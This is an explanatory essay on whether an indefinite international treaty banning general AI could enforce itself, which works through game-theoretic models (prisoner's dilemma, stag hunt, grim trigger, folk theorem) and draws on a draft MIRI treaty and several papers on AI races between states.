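# Can an Indefinite Ban on General AI Enforce Itself? Repeated Games and Self-Enforcing Treaties

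## What would an indefinite ban on general AI be, and who would enforce it?

An indefinite ban on general AI would be an international agreement in which states promise, with no end date, not to build general AI or let anyone under their jurisdiction build it. No such agreement exists. General AI here means AI that can match or exceed people at most kinds of intellectual work. Much of the literature uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for systems at about human level in every cognitive domain, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for systems well beyond that level. People who want a ban mostly fear that developers do not know how to keep such systems under human control, and that a mistake could be impossible to undo.

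Police and courts would enforce a national law against building general AI, but no authority above the states that sign a treaty can enforce it. A ban by treaty would therefore last only while each state able to build general AI preferred keeping the ban to breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help work out when that condition holds. Economists have used it for decades to study cartels, arms races and environmental treaties, and a few have recently applied it to pauses in AI development.

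### The most developed draft

The fullest text of such a ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. It contains fifteen draft articles, commentary, and precedents drawn mostly from nuclear and chemical arms control. MIRI's *Summary* covers the same articles briefly in plain language.

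Article I bars every party from developing or deploying superintelligence, which Article II defines as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. An inspector cannot check for that capability before the system exists. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a trained system can do, but nobody can predict that with confidence, so they limit the computation used in training instead. They also aim to stop progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, so the draft can serve as an example of a ban on general AI, although its title mentions only superintelligence.

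The limits are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of a training run. No party may permit a run above 10²⁴ operations, or further training of an existing model above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and the ceiling need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs need no permission. The ceiling is low enough to rule out training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take around a week to reach the 10²² threshold for approval.

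Sixteen H100s, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, is also the largest cluster anyone may keep outside monitored sites. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state must find its larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train or AI chips more powerful, since developers could otherwise get around a limit on computation by using it more efficiently. Work on narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal.

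The Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, sets policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under it keeps the registers of chips, coordinates inspections and adjusts the thresholds, subject to a veto by either Council member. States' own intelligence services supply much of the information, and whistleblowers can claim protection and asylum. A party that suspects a hidden project can request a challenge inspection, for which the host must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call. But the Council must approve each challenge inspection unanimously, so under the draft's wording either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on the separate verification effort it runs with its own means.

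Violators first face trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans. If those fail, or there is no time for them, Article XII lets any party with credible evidence take "Protective Actions": cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, or military strikes on the facilities involved. The other parties agree in advance not to treat a measured strike as aggression, and the Council reviews whether it was necessary and proportionate. The agreement has no end date, though Scher and colleagues intend it to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. A state may leave on twelve months' notice, but it must first surrender or disable its large clusters, and it may still be targeted after it leaves.

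The Technical Body has no police or army, and the Council members fund it. Each sanction or strike in the draft would happen only if a state decided to carry it out, at its own cost and risk.

Governments are a long way from any of this, and Scher and colleagues themselves write that the political will does not yet exist. In September 2026 the leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. They asked UN members to explore an international institution for standards and verification, but the call contains no ban, and the United States and China did not sign it. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). A few days later he signed a voluntary accord on audits and internal controls with six AI companies, as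 Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). In November, six other governments and ten companies promised shared evaluation and risk management in the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

### Joining a treaty and obeying it

Theorists call an agreement self-enforcing when every party prefers to join and keep it, given what the others will do if it does not. Such a treaty cannot rely on an outside enforcer. Sanctions, a resumed race or even air strikes can help hold it together, but only if the states that threaten them would still want to carry them out when the time came.

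A treaty can fail to hold a state through lack of participation, when the state never joins or later leaves, or through lack of compliance, when it breaks the rules while a member. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, has had trouble mainly with participation. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without ever signing, and North Korea withdrew and continued its programme despite UN sanctions. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which also had unlimited duration, broke down over compliance. The United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia later announced that it would no longer abide by the terms.

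Refusing to join and cheating also call for different remedies. Inspectors may catch a member that secretly trains a forbidden model, but they have no right to enter a country that never signed. Benefits reserved for members, such as access to chips, may persuade a reluctant state to join without stopping it from cheating. A measure that helps with one problem can also make the other worse. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a model of AI pauses by an economist at Texas A&M University, draws on Scott Barrett's argument about environmental treaties that the terms must make both participation and compliance self-enforcing. In the model, more monitoring makes cheating less attractive, but each country has to pay for it, and beyond some point a government would rather not join.

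### The ban as a game

The players in a game are the decision-makers, here two states that could each build general AI. A strategy is a plan of action, and in the simplest version each state has only two, to keep the ban or to develop general AI. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, all things considered, so a player always prefers a higher payoff.

Two players with two strategies each can produce four combinations, and from one state's point of view each has its own payoff:

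- T, for temptation, is what a state gets from an unanswered breakout, in which it develops general AI while the other holds back.
- C is what it gets when both keep the ban.
- R is what it gets from a race, in which both develop general AI.
- S is what it gets from restraint while its rival breaks out.

Gan sets T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6 for both countries. These values are illustrations, not estimates, based on assumptions about the risks of catastrophe, the costs of development and the value of strategic control. Each cell in the table lists State A's payoff first and State B's second.

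| | State B keeps the ban | State B develops general AI |
|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps the ban** | 2.5, 2.5 (C, C) | 0.6, 3.2 (S, T) |
| **State A develops general AI** | 3.2, 0.6 (T, S) | 1.0, 1.0 (R, R) |

Suppose the two states choose once, at the same time, and neither can see what the other is doing until it is too late to respond. State A does not know what B will do, so it considers both cases. If B keeps the ban, A gets 2.5 by keeping it too and 3.2 by breaking it, a gain of 0.7. If B is developing general AI, A gets 0.6 by holding back and 1.0 by joining the race, a gain of 0.4. A does better by breaking the ban in both cases. Game theorists call a strategy strictly dominant when it is better than the alternative whatever the other player does. B faces the same payoffs, so breaking the ban is strictly dominant for B too.

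Both states therefore develop general AI, and each gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if both held back. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. If either state stopped racing by itself, its payoff would fall from 1.0 to 0.6. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either state could raise its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2 by developing general AI. A one-sided breakout is not an equilibrium either, because the state left behind would do better to race. A game with this ranking of payoffs, T above C above R above S, is called a prisoner's dilemma.

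Trust does not help here. Suppose A believes that B will keep the ban with probability p. A's expected gain from breaking the ban is then 0.7p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.3p. This is positive for every value of p and rises with p, from 0.4 if A is certain that B will cheat to 0.7 if A is certain that B will comply. So as long as the four payoffs stayed the same, neither signatures nor assurances of good intentions, even if believed, would save the ban in this version of the game.

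If one state breaks out of mutual restraint, it gains 0.7 and its rival loses 1.9, so their combined payoff falls from 5.0 to 3.8. If the rival can respond, the race that follows leaves them with a total of 2.0. Even if both governments understand this, it does not change what either should do in a single unwatched round, because neither controls the other's choice.

This result depends largely on the choice being single and unwatched, whereas real governments watch each other and meet again. If a state knew that its rival would discover a breakout in time and restart its own programme, it could expect 1.0 from cheating instead of 3.2, which is less than the 2.5 it would get from the ban. If the two had to deal with each other year after year, a state would also have to weigh a gain now against the loss of cooperation later.

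### What makes AI harder than the textbook case

In textbook repeated games, the payoffs usually stay fixed, the players stay the same, and each player sees what the others did in the last round. All three assumptions would be hard to meet under a ban on general AI.

The payoffs would shift as training came to need less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If their restrictions on research did nothing to slow this, a model just over their ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would need only about 10²² in a little over four years. Runs below 10²² need no permission, so a developer could then train a forbidden model without an inspector's approval. Payoffs could also shift in the ban's favour, for instance if an accident convinced governments that a breakout would be as dangerous to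 the state attempting it as to everyone else.

New players would also enter. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two-by-two table leaves out that developer's state, which may have had no say in the original bargain and may see little reason to honour it.

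A state might also fail to detect a violation. Scher and colleagues think that a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large project with many researchers and chips. They are less sure it would notice a handful of people working on some other approach to machine intelligence with commonly available hardware. Cheaper training would make detection harder, because more states could afford a programme and each would have less equipment to hide. Even if no such programme exists, a government that suspects one must compare the 0.6 it would get by waiting with the 1.0 it would get by racing, and may break the ban as a result.

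## Does each state really gain by breaking the ban?

Gan's payoffs make the ban a prisoner's dilemma, because an unanswered breakout (T = 3.2) is worth more to a state than mutual restraint (C = 2.5). Several writers deny that real governments face this dilemma. They argue that general AI would be so dangerous, even to the state that built it, that a government would rather keep the ban if it were sure its rival would too.

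### Two games that look alike

In a coordination game, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, C is above T, so a state does better by keeping the ban if its rival keeps it too. But in both games R is above S, so a state does better by racing if its rival races.

The coordination game is also called the trust dilemma or the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Neither would leave to chase a rabbit if sure that the other would stay. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argue in Fortune (2026) that global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race. Such a game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both states hold back and a worse one in which both race.

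A shared danger can turn one game into the other. Suppose both governments learn that general AI would do extra harm to everyone, whoever built it. This lowers T, R and S by the same amount and does not change C. With Gan's values, any extra harm above 0.7 brings T below C. If the extra harm is 1.0, a breakout is worth 2.2, a race 0, and restraint while the rival breaks out −0.4.

State A's best choice did not depend on trust in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it does. With an extra cost of 1.0, A gains 0.3 by keeping the ban if B also keeps it, and loses 0.4 if B does not. A should keep the ban only if it thinks B is at least 57% likely to comply. With an extra cost of 2.0, that threshold falls to 24%. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) similarly argues that restraint under a safety pact is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other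 is also constrained.

### Where the line falls

Three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, worked out what separates the two games. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), two countries choose once, at the same time, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one of them then reaches AGI first. The result depends on four quantities:

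- A is the payoff to the country that gets AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology later.
- x is the probability that a country at the baseline pace gets AGI first although its rival accelerates. It is below 0.5. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is the cost that both countries bear if either accelerates, for example through misuse, loss of control or war.

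If both countries stay at the baseline pace, each can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. It therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c by accelerating, which is the extra chance of coming first, times how much more first place is worth than second, minus the shared cost. When (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, accelerating is the dominant strategy and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When it is smaller, they are in a coordination game.

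Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. A country that accelerates alone then raises its chance of winning by 25 percentage points. Winning is worth 8 more than second place, so the expected gain is 2. The table shows one country's expected payoffs with a shared cost below 2 and with one above it.

| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate alone (T) | 7 | 5 |
| Both at baseline pace (C) | 6 | 6 |
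| Both accelerate (R) | 5 | 3 |
| Baseline pace while the rival accelerates (S) | 3 | 1 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |

If the rival is accelerating, a country bears the shared cost c whatever it does. That cost therefore doesn't affect its decision, and it gains 2 by accelerating in either column.

Someone always builds AGI in this model, and also in a version that Abraham and colleagues repeat over many rounds. The model is therefore more relevant to how fast states would develop general AI than to whether they would ban it. If both states complied with a ban, there would be no general AI. A state that broke the ban would also have no competitor to beat, so it would be more likely to come first than a state that merely accelerates its development.

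*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, uses payoffs closer to those of a ban. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get zero. If one side builds it, that side loses control with probability q, which does harm D to everyone, and otherwise wins a prize V. The expected payoff from building it alone is (1 − q)V − qD, which is negative when q is above V/(V + D). If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when q passes 10%.

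That formula does not include the harm of losing to a rival. This harm gives a state a reason to race only if the state thinks its rival might race too.

### Four possible worlds

The RAND model treats the two countries as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one of them lead and ask when both would choose a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses, and the outcome depends on four variables:

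- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard in computing power, research and wealth. It is zero if they are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1 and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence falls on both states. A cost of 2 is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
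- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects how little anyone knows about what it takes to build superintelligence. When it is high, a lead or a sprint does less to settle who wins.

If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a pausing state that wins has none. The 15% is a judgement by Roussel and colleagues, based on expert surveys that give a wide range of estimates. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters as severe as a permanent loss of control.

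Depending on the four variables, the two states end up in one of four "worlds":

- In Safe Harmony, the possible catastrophe is so bad that both states pause, and this is the only stable outcome.
- Trust is the coordination game. A mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and both states prefer the pause.
- In Preemption, a race is the only stable outcome. The prisoner's dilemma is one case of it.
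- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

The formulas in the paper's appendix give the boundaries between these worlds. For two states that are level, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence would have to be as follows:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
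| 1.0 | 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

So a mutual pause becomes possible at a lower cost if the winner's advantage shrinks or a sprint is less certain to succeed. If the risk were 5% instead of 15%, the boundary between Preemption and Trust in the first row would rise from 1.6 to about 2.9.

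When the capability gap is large, the laggard is harder to keep in the ban than the frontrunner. With the values in the first row and a gap of 0.3, the frontrunner would have about a 95% chance of winning if both states moved at the same pace, and it would pause however high or low the cost was. The laggard would race unless the cost exceeded about 3.9. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, likewise expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

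In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the cost at which both states would keep a mutual pause is lowest when they are level, because any gap gives the state that is behind more reason to race. Yet Roussel and colleagues describe the temptation to sprint as strongest when the two are level. The formulas fit the argument of a Lawfare article that a truce makes more sense the closer the competition is.

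Even if both states pause in this model, one of them eventually wins safely. An indefinite ban, unlike this pause, would deny that prize to both, so a government that badly wanted the benefits of superintelligence would be harder to hold to a ban than these figures suggest.

### Is restraint in a state's own interest?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the fullest argument, in *The Manhattan Trap*, that a state would not gain by breaking the ban while others kept it. They start from two assumptions that advocates of racing share, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. Under these assumptions, rivals would have reason to attack a superintelligence project before it was finished. A system able to overpower the world's armies would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and if they kept control,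 the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions. They conclude that a state would race only if it believed that another state would.

That exception can be large. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance that building superintelligence would end in a fatal loss of control, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about survival would build it. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build it either. The argument also depends on rivals noticing a project early enough to attack it. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required, but they acknowledge that cheaper or more widely distributed training could make control harder.

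Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the rewards of racing may be smaller than its advocates think, and that racing makes a state's opponents more likely to race.

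In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) argues more cautiously that AGI development may become a prisoner's dilemma without intervention. Young's model has a cooperative equilibrium if the developers gain enough from shared knowledge, can afford verification, and face credible punishment for defecting. The proof is only a sketch, and it relies on a theorem for games in which every player sees every move, whereas the audits in Young's model miss a fifth of the violators they examine. The cooperating developers also build AGI together, so the result supports a joint project more directly than a ban.

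On the other side, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a state a few months behind might never catch up, and that breaking out of a treaty would be too easy. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence offers no precedent. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them and strike back if attacked, but it might have no chance to respond to a rival's superintelligence. Ash wrote that deterrence does not work unless the risk of doom is "well north of 50%".

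Much of this disagreement is about which numbers to put into the same formula. In the forum post's model, the game changes at a 50% risk if losing control is as bad as winning is good. If losing control is nine times as bad, the game changes at 10%. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) first models the competition as a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Cooperation may become possible once the model includes existential risks that accumulate over time.

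But a greater danger does not always favour restraint. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) models a race that has already started, in which the winner takes everything and a catastrophe would ruin both sides. A state that stops is still exposed to the catastrophe its rival might cause, so the risk, however large, does not affect its choice between stopping and racing. The same is true in the RAND model when a country's rival is accelerating. Fear of catastrophe could therefore help to sustain an existing ban but do little to restore it after a race had begun.

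The cancellation holds only if the second racer adds no danger of its own. Roussel and colleagues tie the risk to how carefully the winner proceeds, so a state that drops out of the race lowers the risk for everyone, including itself. This is why, in one scenario of their model, a state would pause even if its rival raced.

### When governments disagree about the danger

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks and rewards in the same way, and Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence as an objective fact. Both papers leave the case where countries' beliefs differ to future work.

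Gan's payoffs show how one state's lack of worry about general AI could be enough to start a race between two. Suppose State A thinks the extra shared harm from general AI is 1.0, while State B thinks it is only 0.3. A would keep the ban if it trusted B. But B values a breakout at 2.9 and mutual restraint at 2.5, so it would break the ban whatever A did. If A knows this, it will race too, because it expects 0 from racing and −0.4 from holding back.

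A ban could also fail if both governments were equally worried but did not know it. Suppose both put the extra cost at 1.0, but A thinks there is an even chance that B puts it at 0.3 and would therefore break the ban. A can then be at most 50% confident that B will comply, but it needs 57% confidence to comply itself, so it breaks a ban that both states wanted to keep.

Assurances would not easily solve this, because even an unworried government gains if its rival holds back. It therefore has a reason to pretend to be worried. Inspections of what a state is building would not reveal how dangerous its leaders think general AI is.

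Public evidence about those beliefs is mixed. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments now take loss of control more seriously, citing the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. But China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* says American policy has since moved from shared safety towards competitive advantage. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI while China endorsed multilateral oversight, a reversal of the two countries' roles two years earlier.

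A diplomatic position is weak evidence of how a government weighs the risk in private. China might want oversight because it fears a catastrophe, or because it is behind and wants the leading country to slow down. If the second explanation is right, China could support a ban and still be tempted to break it. Other states would then have to deter China by threatening to withdraw something it would still want after the breakout.

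## How can repeated dealings keep a ban in force, and how patient must states be?

A state would still want its rival's continued restraint after a breakout. In a single round, the rival cannot respond by withdrawing that restraint, because the game is already over. If two states face the same choice many times, each can make its restraint tomorrow depend on what the other does today.

### The grim trigger

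Suppose State A and State B face an endless series of rounds. In each round, both decide whether to keep the ban, then see what the other did. Both follow a strategy called grim trigger, keeping the ban until either state breaks it and developing general AI in every round after that. Gan's four payoffs now represent what a state gets in each round. This changes Gan's model, in which a breakout runs to its conclusion and nobody can punish it afterwards.

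States usually care less about a payoff the later it comes. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a state gives to a payoff one round away. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 counts as 0.9 if it is one round away and 0.81 if it is two rounds away.

If both states keep the ban forever, A can expect

C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ).

If A breaks the ban now, it gets T once. B races from the next round on, A does best to race too, and so A can expect

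T + δR + δ²R + … = T + δR/(1 − δ).

A keeps the ban if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The right-hand side is the temptation ratio, the gain from an unanswered breakout divided by what the rival's response would take away. In the running example it is 0.7/2.2, or 0.318, so a state will keep the ban if it gives the next round at least 32% of the weight it gives the present one. At a discount factor of 0.9, lasting restraint is worth 25, compared with 12.2 for a breakout followed by a permanent race.

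A bigger prize raises the threshold. If T is 10 instead of 3.2 and nothing else changes, the threshold is 7.5/9, or 0.833. If T is 100, it is 0.985. The threshold approaches 1 as T grows, so for a large enough prize hardly any real government would be patient enough.

The payoff S helps make the threat believable, although it does not appear in the formula. Once A has broken out and is expected to keep racing, B gets 1.0 a round by racing and only 0.6 by holding back, so B would carry out its threat. Game theorists call a set of strategies a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points reached only after a violation. Grim trigger meets this standard here whenever δ is at or above the temptation ratio.

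### What patience consists of

How easily a state can meet the threshold of 0.318 depends on the length of a round, which could be a month or a decade. For a ban, a round lasts from when a violator starts to gain until the other state's response takes the gain away. A government that discounts the future by 5% a year has a yearly discount factor of 1/1.05, or 0.952. If the punishment comes five years after the violator starts to gain, the discount factor for the round is 1/1.05 to the fifth power, or 0.784.

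The relationship might also end for reasons unrelated to any violation, such as a war or a third country building general AI. Axelrod (2000) argues that players who do not know when a game will end have reason to cooperate, because of "the shadow of the future". A higher chance of the relationship ending weakens that reason. If the chance is 10% a year, a state should multiply its yearly discount factor by 0.9 to get its effective discount factor. Leaders who expect to lose office soon may have an even lower one.

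The table gives the effective discount factor, at illustrative rates, for punishments that arrive one, five and ten years after the violator starts to gain.

| Yearly discount rate | Yearly chance that the relationship ends | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0.952 | 0.784 | 0.614 |
| 10% | 0% | 0.909 | 0.621 | 0.386 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.857 | 0.463 | 0.214 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.818 | 0.367 | 0.134 |

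With Gan's payoffs, a ban would survive a five-year delay in every row and a ten-year delay in the first two. With T at 10, it would survive only a one-year delay, except in the last row, where it would fail even then. A state that discounts by 5% a year and expects the relationship to last could be deterred by a punishment 23 years away in the original example, but only by one less than four years away if T were 10.

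Experimenters can set the discount factor by deciding at random after each round whether to play another. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people play a prisoner's dilemma with an AI, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. A player gets 37 for defecting alone, 30 for mutual cooperation and 17 for mutual defection. The threshold is (37 − 30)/(37 − 17) = 0.35, close to that in the running example, and the 0.8 chance of continuing is well above it.

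In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) apply the same threat to AI development. Their players are two firms, though they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Safety advances at a fixed speed, and if either firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Restraint means "pacing", or developing no faster than safety allows, so the model describes a slowdown, not a ban.

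When each firm can see the other's progress at once, a violator gains almost nothing before its rival responds. Grim trigger can then sustain pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as a race, provided the risk is not so high that firms would refuse to race even as a punishment. Fudenberg and Koh also let firms hide their progress for a fixed lag. A violator can use the lag to build a lead, which it keeps after its rival starts racing. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing can last only if the lag is short enough. If the risk is the same at any distance above the safety level, the discount factor over the lag must again be at least (T − C)/(T − R).

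Patience also helps in their model because, if the risk of disaster rises as a race goes on, a patient firm gives more weight to the later, most dangerous stages. The simple formula leaves out this effect.

### What forgiveness costs

Under grim trigger, a single violation ends the ban for good, and so does a single false accusation that both sides act on. States that fear a race might prefer a punishment with a way back. Suppose they race for N rounds after a violation and then restore the ban. A violator still gains T − C at once, but it now loses C − R only in the next N rounds, so the threat deters it if

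δ + δ² + … + δᴺ ≥ (T − C)/(C − R).

The table gives the lowest discount factor at which punishments of different lengths would work.

| Length of the race | T = 3.2 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.467 | never enough |
| 2 rounds | 0.347 | never enough |
| 6 rounds | 0.318 | 0.948 |
| 10 rounds | 0.318 | 0.869 |
| Forever | 0.318 | 0.833 |

In the running example, the states can forgive a violation after racing for two rounds and still deter it almost as well as with a permanent race. But if T is 10, the violator gains 7.5 once and then loses 1.5 in each round of punishment, so five rounds or fewer could not deter even a very patient state. The calculation assumes that the states can stop racing and return to their earlier position, which may be impossible once general AI exists.

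Tit-for-tat is the best-known forgiving strategy. As Axelrod defines it, a player cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. A state facing tit-for-tat could break the ban once, hold back in the next round while its rival retaliated, and then return to mutual restraint. It would gain 0.7 now and lose C − S, or 1.9, a round later. To deter this, the discount factor must be at least 0.7/1.9, or 0.368, compared with 0.318 for grim trigger. With T at 10, tit-for-tat could not deter at all, because a state that broke the ban every other round would average 5.3, more than twice what it gets from the ban.

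The threat to retaliate is also hard to believe. If both states play tit-for-tat and A breaks the ban once, B retaliates in the next round, A retaliates in the round after, and they keep alternating, averaging 1.9 each per round. If B let the first violation pass, both could return to 2.5 per round. B prefers to let it pass whenever its discount factor is above 0.368, the same range in which the threat is supposed to deter A. So tit-for-tat is not subgame-perfect in this game. Threatening a race of fixed length avoids this weakness, because neither state can gain by holding back while the other races. But both would gain by agreeing to cancel the race early, and subgame perfection does not rule that out.

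### The folk theorem

Patient states could sustain many arrangements besides an equal ban. Game theorists knew a general result of this kind in the 1950s, before anyone had published it, and they came to call it the folk theorem. It concerns the average payoffs that players can get over an endless game, and its exact statement depends on two terms:

- Payoffs are feasible if some mixture of the game's outcomes, spread over time, would produce them.
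- Payoffs are individually rational if each player gets more than its reservation value, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can.

In the running example, the reservation value is 1.0. The worst B can do to A is develop general AI in every round, and A can still get 1.0 by doing the same.

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than it would get in some Nash equilibrium of the single round. They do this by threatening to play that equilibrium forever after a violation. Grim trigger is this method applied to the prisoner's dilemma.

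Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a stronger result for two players. For any feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs, some subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players those payoffs on average if the discount factor is close enough to 1. With three or more players, the result also requires the set of such payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players, which roughly means that the others can reward or punish one player without doing the same to everyone. Friedman's version does not need this condition, so it also covers a ban among many states that rests on the threat of a general race.

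For the two-state ban, both versions cover the same payoffs, because the race payoff and the reservation value are both 1.0. They differ when a punishment could leave a violator worse off than a race would, as sanctions or military strikes might. Such punishments can also hurt the states that carry them out. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, the punisher loses 2 in each round while the violator gets zero. The punisher will do this only if it faces a longer punishment for backing out, and whoever imposes that punishment must face an even longer one for the same reason. When players discount the future, these lengthening threats eventually stop working, because extra years of punishment far in the future count for almost nothing.

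Fudenberg and Maskin avoid the chain in the two-player case by having both players punish each other for a set number of rounds, starting over if either stops early. With more than two players, those who punished get a small permanent bonus afterwards. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would need something similar, since each state would itself suffer losses from any sanction or strike it carried out.

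### A race is an equilibrium too

The folk theorem proves that patient players can cooperate, but it doesn't prove that they will. It also covers unfair arrangements. Suppose B always holds back while A develops general AI in every second round. A averages 2.85 and B averages 1.55. Both averages are above 1.0, so sufficiently patient states could sustain this arrangement too, and B would accept it for fear of something worse.

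Racing in every round is an equilibrium at any discount factor. If A expects B to race whatever happens, A can only lose by holding back. More monitoring does not remove this equilibrium, which persists in Gan's model even when both countries have set up enough monitoring to deter a breakout. Fudenberg and Koh find a middle range of risk in which both pacing and racing are equilibria. In one of their examples, a leading firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.345 if it races. At higher risk, permanent racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium in the version where they see each other's progress immediately, because the leader would gain by slowing down briefly even if its rival never did.

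Repetition has in effect turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, so trust matters again. Suppose A thinks that B will either follow grim trigger or race in every round, and A has the same two options. At a discount factor of 0.784, the table's figure for a 5% rate and a five-year delay, A should keep the ban if it thinks there is at least an 8% chance that B is following grim trigger. At 0.367, A would need to be 70% sure, and at the threshold of 0.318 it would have to be certain. A state therefore needs a discount factor at least equal to the temptation ratio, and a higher one if it doubts its rival.

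A treaty can help in the repeated game even without an enforcer, although signing one made no difference in the single unwatched round. If governments publicly agree on what counts as a violation and what will follow, each could have grounds to expect restraint from the others, and that expectation could be enough to make its own restraint worthwhile.

All of this assumes that the payoffs do not change, that each state sees what the other did, and that there is always another round. It also assumes that the state left behind can still race, which would bring the violator's payoff down from T to R. If the first state to build general AI could use it to stop everyone else from building their own, B's threat to race would no longer deter A, however patient A was.

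## What if one successful violation ends the game?

A state that could block its rivals' programmes for good would get T in every round after a breakout, not just once. In the running example, State A would then get 3.2 a round after a breakout and only 2.5 a round under the ban, so grim trigger could not deter it. If the breakout ended in catastrophe, there would be no later rounds.

Like Hunter Ash, Tan contrasts an AGI race, where the loser has no way to retaliate, with nuclear deterrence, where the victim can strike back. Tan also gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. If the strike has a 10% chance of disarming the enemy, the prize must be worth at least nine times the damage from retaliation, even if retaliation is the attacker's only possible loss. If the chance is 50%, the prize only has to match the damage.

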